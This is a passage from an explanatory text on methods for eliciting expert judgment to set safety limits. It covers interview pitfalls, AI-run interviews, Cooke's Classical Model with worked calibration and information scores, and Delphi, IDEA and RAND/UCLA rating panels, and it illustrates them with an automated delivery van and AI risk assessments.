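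The estimate can miss rare dangers even when its assumptions hold, because it depends on how often people mention a limit, not on how many people die when someone crosses it. Suppose only 1 mention in 1,000 concerns keeping away from a leaking fuel tanker. The chance that none of 60 mentions concerns the tanker is 0.999⁶⁰, or 94%, and for 120 mentions it is 89%. A team therefore has to look for grave dangers directly. It can go through accident reports and injury claims, list the ways the van could kill someone, and ask the experts about each.

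### How these interviews go wrong

An interviewer can easily suggest the answer. "What did you notice?" is more neutral than "Was it the rain that made you slow down?", which invites a yes. "What if" questions carry a similar risk because the interviewer chooses what to change. Decoys help, and a colleague can check the recordings for suggestive wording. Keeping interviews consistent is harder in a large team. Militello, Salwei and colleagues, in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, list standardizing the interviews among the practical challenges of a study with 102 anesthesiologists.

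Experts also give textbook answers. The driver's "15 in the wet" lies within the 15 to 20 mph implied by the California handbook, so she may be repeating the handbook's limit rather than giving her own. In *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues compared what people said with what they did at DNV, a company whose surveyors inspect ships for certification. In interviews, the surveyors gave simplified and generalized descriptions of their work. During more than 80 hours of observation, the researchers saw them rely on gut feeling and keep adapting the procedure to the ship.

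The developers of the surveyors' new software had already held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, but they did not know the field well and filled gaps in what they had heard with their own logic. An interviewer who knows nothing about driving might never ask about the parked van, while one who drives for a living may not ask what "clear" means because he thinks it obvious. Pairing an insider with an outsider guards against both mistakes, and riding along in the van will help them ask better questions.

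Hindsight especially distorts accounts of incidents. Once the boy has rolled out, the driver may sincerely remember being wary of the tall van. The interviewer should stop the story before the boy appears and ask what she knew at that moment. He can also check her vehicle's tracker. If it shows that she lifted her foot only after the boy came into view, the hidden sidewalk didn't make her slow down.

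### Experts who judge and write rules for AI

When the limit concerns what an AI system says, interviewers can use the system's own output as the incident to discuss. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe adapting cognitive task analysis to develop criteria for evaluating AI, using several hundred hours of interviews. They showed senior practitioners AI-generated responses and asked about the cues, comparisons and counterfactuals behind each judgment. A small group then turned the recurring reasoning into written standards.

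In a test on AI news reporting, two experts applied the standards to new responses. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.83 and 0.69 for source quality and 0.72 for neutrality. Automated judges built on the standards also matched the experts' consensus on source quality much better than language models without them. The standards were evidently clear enough for others to use, but they could still be wrong. The comparison was also only with models that had no such standards, so it doesn't show whether ordinary interviews would have worked as well.

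Experts can also write the rules themselves and try them out immediately. For *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) spent 15 weeks observing 19 workshops in which nine mental health experts helped OpenAI draft rules for answering users' mental health questions. The experts wanted to test their ideas on the model as they went, so the researchers built a shared editor called PolicyPad. A small group drafts a policy in it, while each member privately tests a language model that follows the current draft. An expert who gets a bad response can add it to the shared document for the group to discuss.

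Twenty-two experts in mental health and law tried PolicyPad in eight groups. It led to more novel rules than a baseline tool did, with novelty judged against existing policies, including those published by OpenAI and Anthropic. The new rules were more specific about when the model should defer to a human expert and what it should find out early in a conversation. When to defer is a safety limit that the existing policies had left vague. But novel rules can still be bad, so counting them does not show that users are safer. Experts who test on a single model may also fit their wording to its mistakes, so the team should try the finished rules on another model.

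### Interviews run by language models

Several groups have had language models conduct the interviews, usually with other language models playing the people interviewed, and the results vary widely. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025), a model questioned simulated employees about a company's data table and achieved full recall in 94.9% of 864 runs. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the best of seven models drew out only 32% of what simulated customers wanted from a website but had not said. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an interviewer that worked through a structured map of topics improved on earlier systems by up to 33% on this measure.

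Simulated people are a poor test of whether an interviewer can elicit tacit knowledge, because everything they know is already text. Interviews with them can show whether the interviewer covers the relevant topics and follows up, but not whether it could help a driver describe a cue she has never put into words.

*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers on 450 real people and on simulated ones. The topics were weight management, Asian American identity and the use of AI at work. Results from simulated and real people had an average correlation of .86 across 12 measures, but only .60 for how comfortable people felt. When simulated participants did not want to discuss something, they said so, while real ones more often kept quiet and complained in the survey afterwards. A driver who breaks the depot's speed rule would have even more reason to keep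 quiet. The interviewers' most common failure was repeating themselves, and one person objected to hearing the same question for the sixth time. An expert pressed like that might make up a limit just to move on.

Simulated tests can also favor different interviewers than tests with real people do. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) describes an interviewer that plans ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue. With 200 simulated workers, it covered its topics better than four rivals, and a simple interviewer that goes through a list came fourth of the five. When Ivey and colleagues ran the same five on real people, the simple one covered the most. The two tests used different topics and underlying models, so both results may be correct, but one simulation isn't enough to choose an interviewer. In SparkMe's own trial with 70 real workers from seven professions, participants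 and their professional peers rated its interviews above those of one rival. Those interviews were about using AI at work, and none of these trials involved asking experts where danger begins.

For now, a model could reasonably collect incidents from hundreds of drivers while people conduct the critical decision interviews. Before giving the model more of the work, a team could test it the way *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) tested an AI interviewer, by giving it the participants' side of real interviews and comparing its choices with the human expert's at the same points. Using recordings of good interviews about safety limits, the team could see whether the model asks about the parked van or moves on to the next topic.

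## Numerical estimates weighted by each expert's calibration

An interview can reveal the cue that makes a driver slow down, but a numerical limit also depends on facts she may never have estimated, such as how far a loaded van travels before it stops. If nobody can measure such a fact yet, engineers can ask several experts for estimates, which will probably differ. The *Classical Model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s, combines the estimates by giving the most weight to experts who have shown, on other questions from their field, that they can judge their own uncertainty accurately.

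### Percentiles and calibration questions

Each expert answers every question with three numbers, her 5th, 50th (median) and 95th percentiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile, a 50% chance that it is below the median, and a 5% chance that it is above the 95th percentile. She is therefore 90% confident that it lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

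Some of the questions are *calibration questions*, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel on food poisoning. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The organizers used such questions to check whether each expert's intervals contained the true value about as often as she expected. They did not expect anyone to know the exact answer, which was 200.

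Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rate calibration questions by how close they are to the questions of interest and by whether their answers exist yet. The delivery van examples are invented.

| Subject | Answer | Rating | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same field | Still to come | Best | Emergency stops that the depot's vans will log next month |
| Same field | Already recorded | Reasonable | Stopping distance of an older van in an unpublished wet-road test |
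| Neighboring field | Still to come | Reasonable | Emergency stops that the city's buses will log next month |
| Neighboring field | Already recorded | Last resort | Injuries involving the city's bicycle couriers two years ago |

Calibration questions should have the same format as the questions of interest and require judgment rather than memory. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten. Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 questions of interest.

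### Scoring accuracy

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the truth falls in them with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). With *N* = 10 calibration questions, she should expect 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true answers in the four intervals. Let *s*ᵢ be the fraction that actually fell in interval *i*. The *relative information* measures how far these fractions are from the expected ones:

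*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

Here Σ means the sum over the four intervals, ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty interval adds nothing. The result is zero if the fractions match *p* exactly, and it grows as they move away. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that if the answers really do fall independently with probabilities *p*, then 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*) approximately follows a standard statistical curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The *statistical accuracy score* is the p-value of this test:

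Cal = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*)

An expert's calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the expected pattern by at least as much as this expert did. Suppose three experts answer the same ten questions.

| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | 2*N* × *I* | Accuracy score |
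|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |

For expert A, the two outer intervals each contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069, and the two inner ones each contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The four contributions sum to 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. Her score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten questions, because each interval must contain a whole number of answers. Expert B was badly overconfident. About one of the ten answers should have fallen outside her 90% intervals, but seven did.

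The difference between A and C means much less. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts with these same patterns whose estimates differed only in four medians. The lower-scoring expert's four medians were exactly right. The scoring counts an answer that equals the median as falling below it, so her exact guesses reduced her score by more than half. Hanea and Nane advise treating scores above about 0.05 as roughly equivalent.

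### Scoring information and pooling the estimates

An expert can avoid surprises by giving enormous intervals. If all ten answers fell inside them, five on each side of her medians, she would score 0.55 for accuracy and tell the engineers almost nothing. The Classical Model therefore also scores how concentrated each expert's estimates are. For each question, the analyst takes the range from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave (for a calibration question, the range must also include the true answer) and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*ᵢ is the share of this range that the expert's interval *i* takes up, her *information score* for the question is

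Inf = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

A score of zero means that she has spread her probability evenly over the whole range. Narrower intervals generally raise the score.

Now suppose the automated van has not been built yet. The experts estimate how many meters it will need to stop from 20 mph on a wet street with a full load. Their lowest value is 9 and their highest is 19, so the extended range runs from 8 to 20 meters. Expert A's intervals take up 2, 3, 5 and 2 of these 12 meters, which gives her an information score of 0.179.

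| Expert | 5th | 50th | 95th | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 m | 13 m | 18 m | 0.828 | 0.179 | 0.148 | 45% |
| B | 9 m | 10 m | 11 m | 0.0001 | 1.357 | 0.0001 | 0% |
| C | 13 m | 15 m | 19 m | 0.395 | 0.450 | 0.178 | 55% |

An expert's weight is proportional to her accuracy score times her information score, or zero if her accuracy score is below a cutoff, *α*. With *α* = 0.05, B gets no weight, and without a cutoff she would get only 0.04%. Accuracy scores differ between experts by factors of thousands, whereas information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of ten, so an expert cannot make up for poor accuracy by being confident. A and C are both acceptably accurate, and C gets more weight because of her higher information score.

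The table uses each expert's information score for the question at hand, which gives what Cooke calls *item weights*. An analyst can instead use each expert's average score over the calibration questions, which gives *global weights* that are the same for every question. According to Cooke, the cutoff is there so that an expert gets the best score in the long run only by stating what she really believes. The theory doesn't fix the value of *α*, so analysts usually try several and keep the one that gives the pooled distribution the highest product of accuracy and information. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

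The final step is to average the experts' probability distributions:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₑ *f*ₑ(*x*)

Here *w*ₑ is expert *e*'s weight as a fraction of the total, and *f*ₑ(*x*) is her probability density at *x* meters, which is constant within each of her intervals. The result for the van is below, next to the results of two simpler methods. One weights the three distributions equally, and the other averages the experts' percentiles.

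| Method | 5th | 50th | 95th | Chance of needing more than 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Model | 10.2 m | 14.5 m | 18.8 m | 32% |
| Equal weights | 9.1 m | 12.9 m | 18.5 m | 21% |
| Averaged percentiles | 10.7 m | 12.7 m | 16.0 m | 5% |

This choice of method matters a great deal if the van will often have only 16 meters to stop. Averaging the percentiles is the easiest method and the most misleading. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert whose 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another whose interval runs from 10 to 11. The averaged interval runs from 5 to 6, where neither expert thinks the truth is likely to be. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaged percentiles failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

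### How experts and pooled estimates have performed

In 2008, Cooke and Louis Goossens published the data from 45 professional studies as the TU Delft database, and researchers have added to it since. The studies cover topics such as nuclear accidents, food poisoning and melting ice sheets. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, officials relied on the method during an eruption that began in 1995 and continued for more than two decades.

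Most of the experts were poorly calibrated. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in the studies before 2006 scored below 0.05 for accuracy. Cooke and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the 530 experts in 49 later studies scored that low. The share depends partly on the test. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) rescored the same 530 experts in five ways. They found that 27% passed Cooke's chi-square test and up to 62% passed the others. But the most lenient tests are less sensitive to overconfidence, which is more dangerous than underconfidence when experts estimate how badly things can go.

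Reputation is a poor guide to which experts will estimate well. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) scored 58 experts on 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much bleached coral the next survey would find. Only 23 scored above 0.05. Some individuals beat their group's pooled estimate, but their credentials would not have identified them in advance.

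Pooling helps a great deal, even with equal weights. Hanea and Nane computed equal-weight and performance-weight distributions for 74 studies, and fewer than 7% of these distributions scored below 0.05. The practical question is how much Cooke's performance weights improve on a plain average of distributions. When Colson and Cooke compared the two, performance weights scored better in 32 of 33 studies, but this test favored them because it used the same questions that had set the weights.

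Analysts seldom learn the true answers to the questions of interest, so a fairer test splits the calibration questions. With ten questions, analysts can set the weights on eight and score the pooled distribution on the other two, then repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights had the higher product of accuracy and information in 26 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 42 of 49 would occur about twice in ten million tries.

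On accuracy alone, however, equal weights did slightly better on the held-out questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Both scores are respectable, since even a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. Performance weights scored higher overall because their distributions were more concentrated. In Colson and Cooke's studies, their information score was about twice that of equal weights when at least half the questions were used to set the weights. That corresponds roughly to 90% intervals half as long.

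Cooke's combined score stays the same if accuracy halves and information doubles, a trade-off that may not suit a safety limit. If the pooled interval for the stopping distance is too narrow, the specification may permit a speed at which the van hits someone, while an interval that is too wide makes parcels arrive late. A team that regards the first error as much worse can reasonably give accuracy more weight than Cooke's product does.

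The weights also improve single best guesses, although the scores don't reward experts for being close to the truth. Cooke and colleagues compared the median of each pooled distribution with a simple average of the experts' medians. The simple average's errors were typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted median and 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weight median. On the ground beef question, the experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of both pooled distributions were close to the true value of 200. So much of the benefit comes from asking for full distributions and pooling them correctly, which requires no calibration questions.

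### Criticisms and replies

Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts on ten questions are mostly luck. For each calibration question, they randomly reassigned the panel's estimates, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If the real experts differed only by luck, about two or three of the real panels should have had an average accuracy above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions. Instead, 20 did, so some people are consistently better at this than others. The researchers also estimated that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels, where weighting would help little.

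Critics also object that the method is judged with the same score that sets its weights. Rongen and colleagues address this by setting weights with one measure of accuracy and judging the result with another. Cooke's weights without the optimized cutoff averaged 0.52 on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between expected and observed frequencies, while equal weights averaged 0.39. Two other tests gave similar results. Equal weights scored better only on a fifth measure, which gives experts higher scores for making their intervals too wide. This answers part of the objection, but the researchers judged the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. Colson and Cooke cite a separate check on held-out questions, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions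 came from only 62 sets of questions, reused in every possible split, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, was the first to ask how the weights perform on new questions. In 2008, he removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses by other researchers used the same approach on more studies, and only one found a significant advantage.

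Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and Colson and Cooke explain why with a coin example. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80%, and the other puts it at 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well and get equal weights, so the pooled forecast for heads is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert looks four times as good on the remaining nine tosses, and the pooled forecast for heads rises to 68%, leaving only a 32% chance for the missing tail. Likewise, if a head is removed, the pooled forecast gives that head only a 32% chance. Over ten tosses, the pooled forecast seems about a hundred times worse than it would with all the data.

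The reply is fair as a criticism of the test, but the example also shows how much a weight can depend on a single answer. This happens in real studies too. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. They conclude that such tests support the method in general, but not the particular weights in any one study.

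Having few questions also makes the accuracy test lenient. Suppose that four of an expert's ten answers fall outside her 90% intervals, two on each side, and that the other six are evenly split. She has had four times as many surprises as she should, but she still scores 0.10 and passes. Hemming and colleagues found that the score can also be very sensitive, with one additional surprise in 13 questions lowering it from 0.93 to 0.53. Ten questions are enough to tell expert A from expert B, but not to rank A and C. Analysts could reduce these problems by using the score mainly to exclude the worst experts, and by checking whether the result changes much when they leave out a question or a person.

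Equal weights work better than performance weights in some studies. In one, eight experts estimated how effective various surgical procedures were. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights had a combined score of 0.61, against 0.36 for equal weights. On held-out questions, they scored less than half as well as equal weights. The best expert on that panel had an accuracy score of only 0.03. Colson and Cooke found that the quality of the best expert was the strongest predictor of whether performance weighting helped, so there is little to gain from it when nobody on the panel is well calibrated.

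In their work on the Great Barrier Reef, Hemming and colleagues combined Cooke's performance weights with the IDEA protocol, in which experts discuss their first estimates and then revise them privately. The weights made the pooled estimates more informative but no more accurate, and the researchers warn that even the gain in informativeness is not guaranteed. They still see value in calibration questions, which provide evidence for whichever method the organizers choose. An organizer could run the held-out test on both performance weights and equal weights, and use equal weights if they perform better.

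### Beliefs about harm, not tolerance of it

The Classical Model can score an expert's beliefs about harm, such as the fleet manager's inflated estimates of strike rates, but not how much harm the manager would tolerate. So receiving 55% of the weight on stopping distances doesn't entitle an expert to the same share of the decision about how much risk people in the street should face.

A team should therefore ask experts to estimate the chance that the van needs more than 16 meters to stop, and separately ask the people entitled to decide for the highest chance they will accept. If they accept 10%, the pooled estimate of 32% rules out 20 mph. If a later test track result lowers the estimate to 4%, the limit can change without anyone reconsidering what is acceptable. Settling disagreements about the acceptable chance is a separate problem.

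In practice, experts may include a safety margin in their estimates. A cautious instructor might add a few meters to every stopping distance because she knows engineers will use her figures to set a speed. Calibration questions can sometimes reveal this. If nine of ten true answers fall below her median, two of them below her 5th percentile, her accuracy score is 0.03. But she may pad her figures only when she thinks lives depend on them. A calibration question about last year's test results wouldn't trigger the same caution, so she would score well and the organizers would miss the padding. They should tell experts that someone else will add the safety margin.

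### Finding calibration questions for AI

Good calibration questions are hard to find even in established fields. Hemming and colleagues struggled to write questions about the Great Barrier Reef that could be answered within three to six months, although scientists monitor it closely. A new AI system has no accident record, and its developers may not know which failures to ask about. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how their systems might fail, but that this is much harder for general-purpose AI systems because they operate in open-ended settings.

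AI developers have an advantage because they can often run tests to produce the answers to calibration questions. Suppose a company wants clinicians to estimate how often a chatbot will miss signs that a user is suicidal. The company could first ask them how many of 500 test conversations will contain such a miss, how many misses a second reviewer will find, and how these numbers will change with longer conversations. It could then run the tests and score the clinicians within days. Questions like these are the best kind because they cover the same subject as the final estimate and nobody knows the answers when the clinicians respond.

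The questions the company can test the clinicians on differ from the ones it needs answered. The clinicians may predict test failures well and still have no idea how many failures lead to a death. Hanea and Nane say researchers don't yet know how well experts carry their knowledge over to neighboring subjects. More serious harms have happened less often, so the calibration questions have to be less closely related to them. For catastrophic harms that have never happened, good scores mainly show that an expert isn't overconfident in general, which is useful to know but doesn't show that her estimate of the catastrophe is right.

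AI forecasts also violate the accuracy score's assumption that the answers to different questions fall independently. Suppose ten calibration questions ask how well next year's models will do on ten tests. An expert who underestimates the general pace of progress could miss all ten in the same direction, and her score would be less than one in a trillion even though she made only one mistake. Another expert could get an excellent score from one lucky guess about the pace. Organizers can reduce this problem by mixing in questions that depend on different things, such as how users behave, how often human reviewers catch errors and how many incidents hospitals report.

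Calibration may also go out of date. An expert who learned how one generation of models fails may be badly wrong about the next, so her weight should expire when the system changes substantially. Asking experts new calibration questions at each major release would take some of their time, but it would show whether the old weights still hold.

### Calibration in AI risk work

Researchers who model AI risks ask experts for numerical estimates, but studies that weight those experts by their performance on calibration questions are hard to find. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists performance weighting among the standard methods in high-stakes fields, but the AI studies it reviews mostly use Delphi-style panels of people or language models. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a "recalibration" process that reconciles disagreeing assessors' estimates with one another but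 does not score them against known answers.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked experts how much AI would help attackers at various stages of a ransomware attack, then checked whether the experts who were further from the group's consensus also reported more uncertainty. The paper notes that this doesn't measure calibration against the truth. An expert who is right when everyone else is wrong would do badly on it. The check is still useful when no answers exist, and reading the estimates revealed other problems. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline that AI assistance was supposed to raise, and another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty. An organizer could catch both errors during the session and ask the experts what they meant.

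Experts may also overestimate the risk of a failure that was recent and widely reported, compared with more common but less memorable ones, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns. A panel on driverless cars that met the week after the Interstate 280 incident might well have overestimated the risk from police cruisers and underestimated the risk from parked vans. Calibration questions on both subjects would help reveal this bias.

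The method can also score computer models. Rongen and colleagues mention a 2022 study that treated COVID-19 forecasting models as experts and weighted them by their past forecasts. A team could do the same with a panel of language models, and could ask each model hundreds of questions, which would tire human experts. The answers would have to date from after the models' training, however, because the test might otherwise measure only recall of training data.

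### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasts of AI progress give good reason to score experts before relying on them. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on several benchmarks a year later. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, their combined median forecast was about 13%, but the actual score was about 50%. The forecasters overestimated progress on another benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could resist deliberate attempts to fool them. They were generalists, so these results are only weak evidence about AI specialists.

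In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists and generalists with excellent forecasting records estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists put it at 8.6% and the generalists at 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One such result can't prove that the 8.6% forecast was badly calibrated, since events given that probability should happen about one time in twelve. But the specialists did better than the generalists, who had earned their reputation on other subjects, so calibration questions from distant fields may be a poor basis for choosing experts.

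Both examples concern what AI can do, but a safety limit depends on what happens when people use it. Someone who correctly predicted the mathematics results may have no idea how often a chatbot's bad advice will injure a patient, and a doctor who knows that may be wrong about next year's chatbot. A panel for an AI limit therefore needs both kinds of expert, with separate calibration questions for each part of the estimate. The developer can use its own tests to score predictions of the chatbot's errors, and hospital records to score predictions of how often similar errors by people cause injuries. If it can't find enough questions for one part, it should weight the experts' distributions for that part equally rather than reuse the weights from the other part.

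## Delphi rounds and panels that rate scenarios

Experts who make estimates alone don't hear what their colleagues know. One driver may have learned that a loaded van brakes badly on a certain hill, while another has only driven there empty. They could share this at a meeting, but the most senior driver might settle the matter by speaking first. Organizers use a *Delphi procedure* to let experts share what they know without pressure to defer to a colleague. Experts answer privately in repeated rounds, and between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons without names.

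RAND, an American research organization, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for military questions. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early trial in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts imagined themselves as Soviet planners and estimated how many atomic bombs would cut American munitions production by a given amount. Between the five questionnaires, the organizers passed on facts and considerations that individual experts had raised. The estimates narrowed from a range of 50 to 5,000 bombs to a range of 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the final range contained the right number.

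### Running the rounds

A van company could use the procedure to ask experts for the highest safe speed past a tall parked van that hides the sidewalk. It would first have to decide who counts as an expert. As with interviews, the drivers it chooses should know different conditions, and they should come from several depots so that they haven't all had the same instructor.

Experience seems to matter too. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) compared six senior strength-training experts with eight less experienced practitioners. The practitioners' ratings agreed in direction with the seniors' 65% of the time, but only 38% of their explanations followed the seniors' reasoning, and many were as vague as "depends on the person". These figures are rough because a single facilitator classified the explanations.

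In the first round, each driver privately gives a speed and her reasons. The organizer sends everyone the full spread of speeds, with the reasons for the high and low ones, and each driver may then revise her answer. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior driver to disagree with a senior one, and for the senior one to change his mind without embarrassment. The organizer still has a lot of influence, because the panel reads the organizer's summary of the reasons. Sending the original comments along with the summary reduces it.

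The organizer should also set a stopping rule before the first round. For example, the panel might stop after three rounds, or sooner if the median moves by less than 1 mph. Without such a rule, the organizer can keep running rounds until the panel gives the answer he hoped for. Waiting for agreement is also risky, because a panel can settle into two stable camps, and further rounds may then only pressure the smaller one into agreeing.

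Panels also need to define consensus in advance, because the definition can determine the result. Speed and Metwally's six senior experts reached some form of consensus on all 159 questions about strength training, but only 60 (38%) met the standard for strong consensus, which was at least 75% agreement for shared reasons. Another 94 counted as "conditional" consensus, which allows ratings to vary if the facilitator finds that the experts' reasons point to the same conditions.

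Conditional agreement is still worth looking for. A driver who answers 12 mph and one who answers 20 mph may agree that the limit depends on whether they can see the sidewalk. The organizer can specify in the question whether the sidewalk is visible and ask again, which is safer than assuming the drivers agreed all along.

### Adding a discussion: the IDEA protocol

Written comments are a slow way to clear up misunderstandings. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi procedure that includes a live discussion. Experts study the question and answer privately, then see one another's answers and discuss them. Each then gives a second private estimate, and the organizers combine these mathematically. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain that the discussion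 is for sharing evidence and resolving ambiguous wording, so the experts don't have to agree at the end.

For each quantity, the expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and her confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. This format is supposed to reduce overconfidence, because she chooses her own range before saying how sure she is of it. Suppose the company asks how often a van will have to brake hard for a pedestrian in its next 1,000 passes along the street. A driver gives a low of 2, a high of 12, and a best guess of 5, and she is 60% confident in the range.

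To compare her with colleagues who chose other confidence levels, the organizers stretch every range to the same level, such as 90%. They multiply the distance from her best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5:

lower end = 5 − 1.5 × (5 − 2) = 0.5

upper end = 5 + 1.5 × (12 − 5) = 15.5

The stretched range is only a convention, since the driver never said she was 90% sure of anything. Organizers often average the ends of these ranges to get a group answer, but this can make a divided panel look confident, as can averaging percentiles, described in the previous section.

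### Rating cases from 1 to 9

Organizers can have a *scenario-rating panel* judge many concrete cases and then infer the limit from the ratings, instead of asking the panel for a number. The best-known version is the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the 1980s to find out how often doctors performed procedures on patients who didn't need them.

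Staff first review the medical evidence and write a list of cases, often hundreds, that combine features such as age, symptoms and test results. Panelists, typically nine, rate each case at home. A 9 means the expected benefits greatly outweigh the expected harms, a 1 means the reverse, and a 5 means they are about equal. At a meeting, each panelist sees their own rating next to the anonymous ratings of the others. The panel discusses the cases its members disagreed on, and everyone rates them again privately.

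The procedure counts as appropriate for a case if the panel's median rating is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it is anything in between. A case also counts as uncertain, whatever its median, if there is *disagreement*, which in a panel of nine means that at least three people rated the case 1 to 3 and at least three rated it 7 to 9.

Suppose nine drivers rate how acceptable it is to pass a tall parked van at 15 mph, with 9 meaning clearly acceptable. Their first ratings, in order, are 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The median is 5, but four drivers gave a low rating and three a high one, so the panel disagrees. At the meeting, the three who gave high ratings explain that they had pictured a van parked against a factory wall, where nobody could step out. The organizers rewrite the case to put a sidewalk behind the van, and the panel rates it again at three speeds.

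| Speed | Second ratings | Median | Rated 1–3 | Rated 7–9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 0 | 7 | Acceptable |
| 13 mph | 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Uncertain (disagreement) |
| 15 mph | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | Unacceptable |

The panel's limit therefore lies above 12 mph and below 15. If just one driver changed a 3 to a 4 at 13 mph, the disagreement would disappear and that speed would be acceptable. Three dissenting drivers can prevent agreement under this rule, but if only two have had a near miss behind a tall van, the other seven can outvote them. The organizers should therefore read the reasons for low ratings even when the panel formally agrees.

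Each rating also mixes facts and values, as the instructor's and the fleet manager's "15" did in the first section. The company should therefore ask each driver for an estimated strike rate alongside the rating.

### How accurate and repeatable the panels are

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), by Gene Rowe and George Wright, reviews the experiments on Delphi's accuracy. Delphi panels were more accurate than a plain average of people's first answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured ways of running a group. The counts of studies leave out the size of the differences. Many of the studies also had students answer general-knowledge questions, with much less detailed feedback than Dalkey and Helmer gave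 their experts.

Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong found a smaller advantage for Delphi in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task* (2011). They had 227 people answer ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of individual answers. They were also more accurate than face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight, but the overall difference from meetings was not statistically significant. The participants had no special knowledge to share on these questions, so the experiment may understate what a panel gains when one member knows something the others don't.

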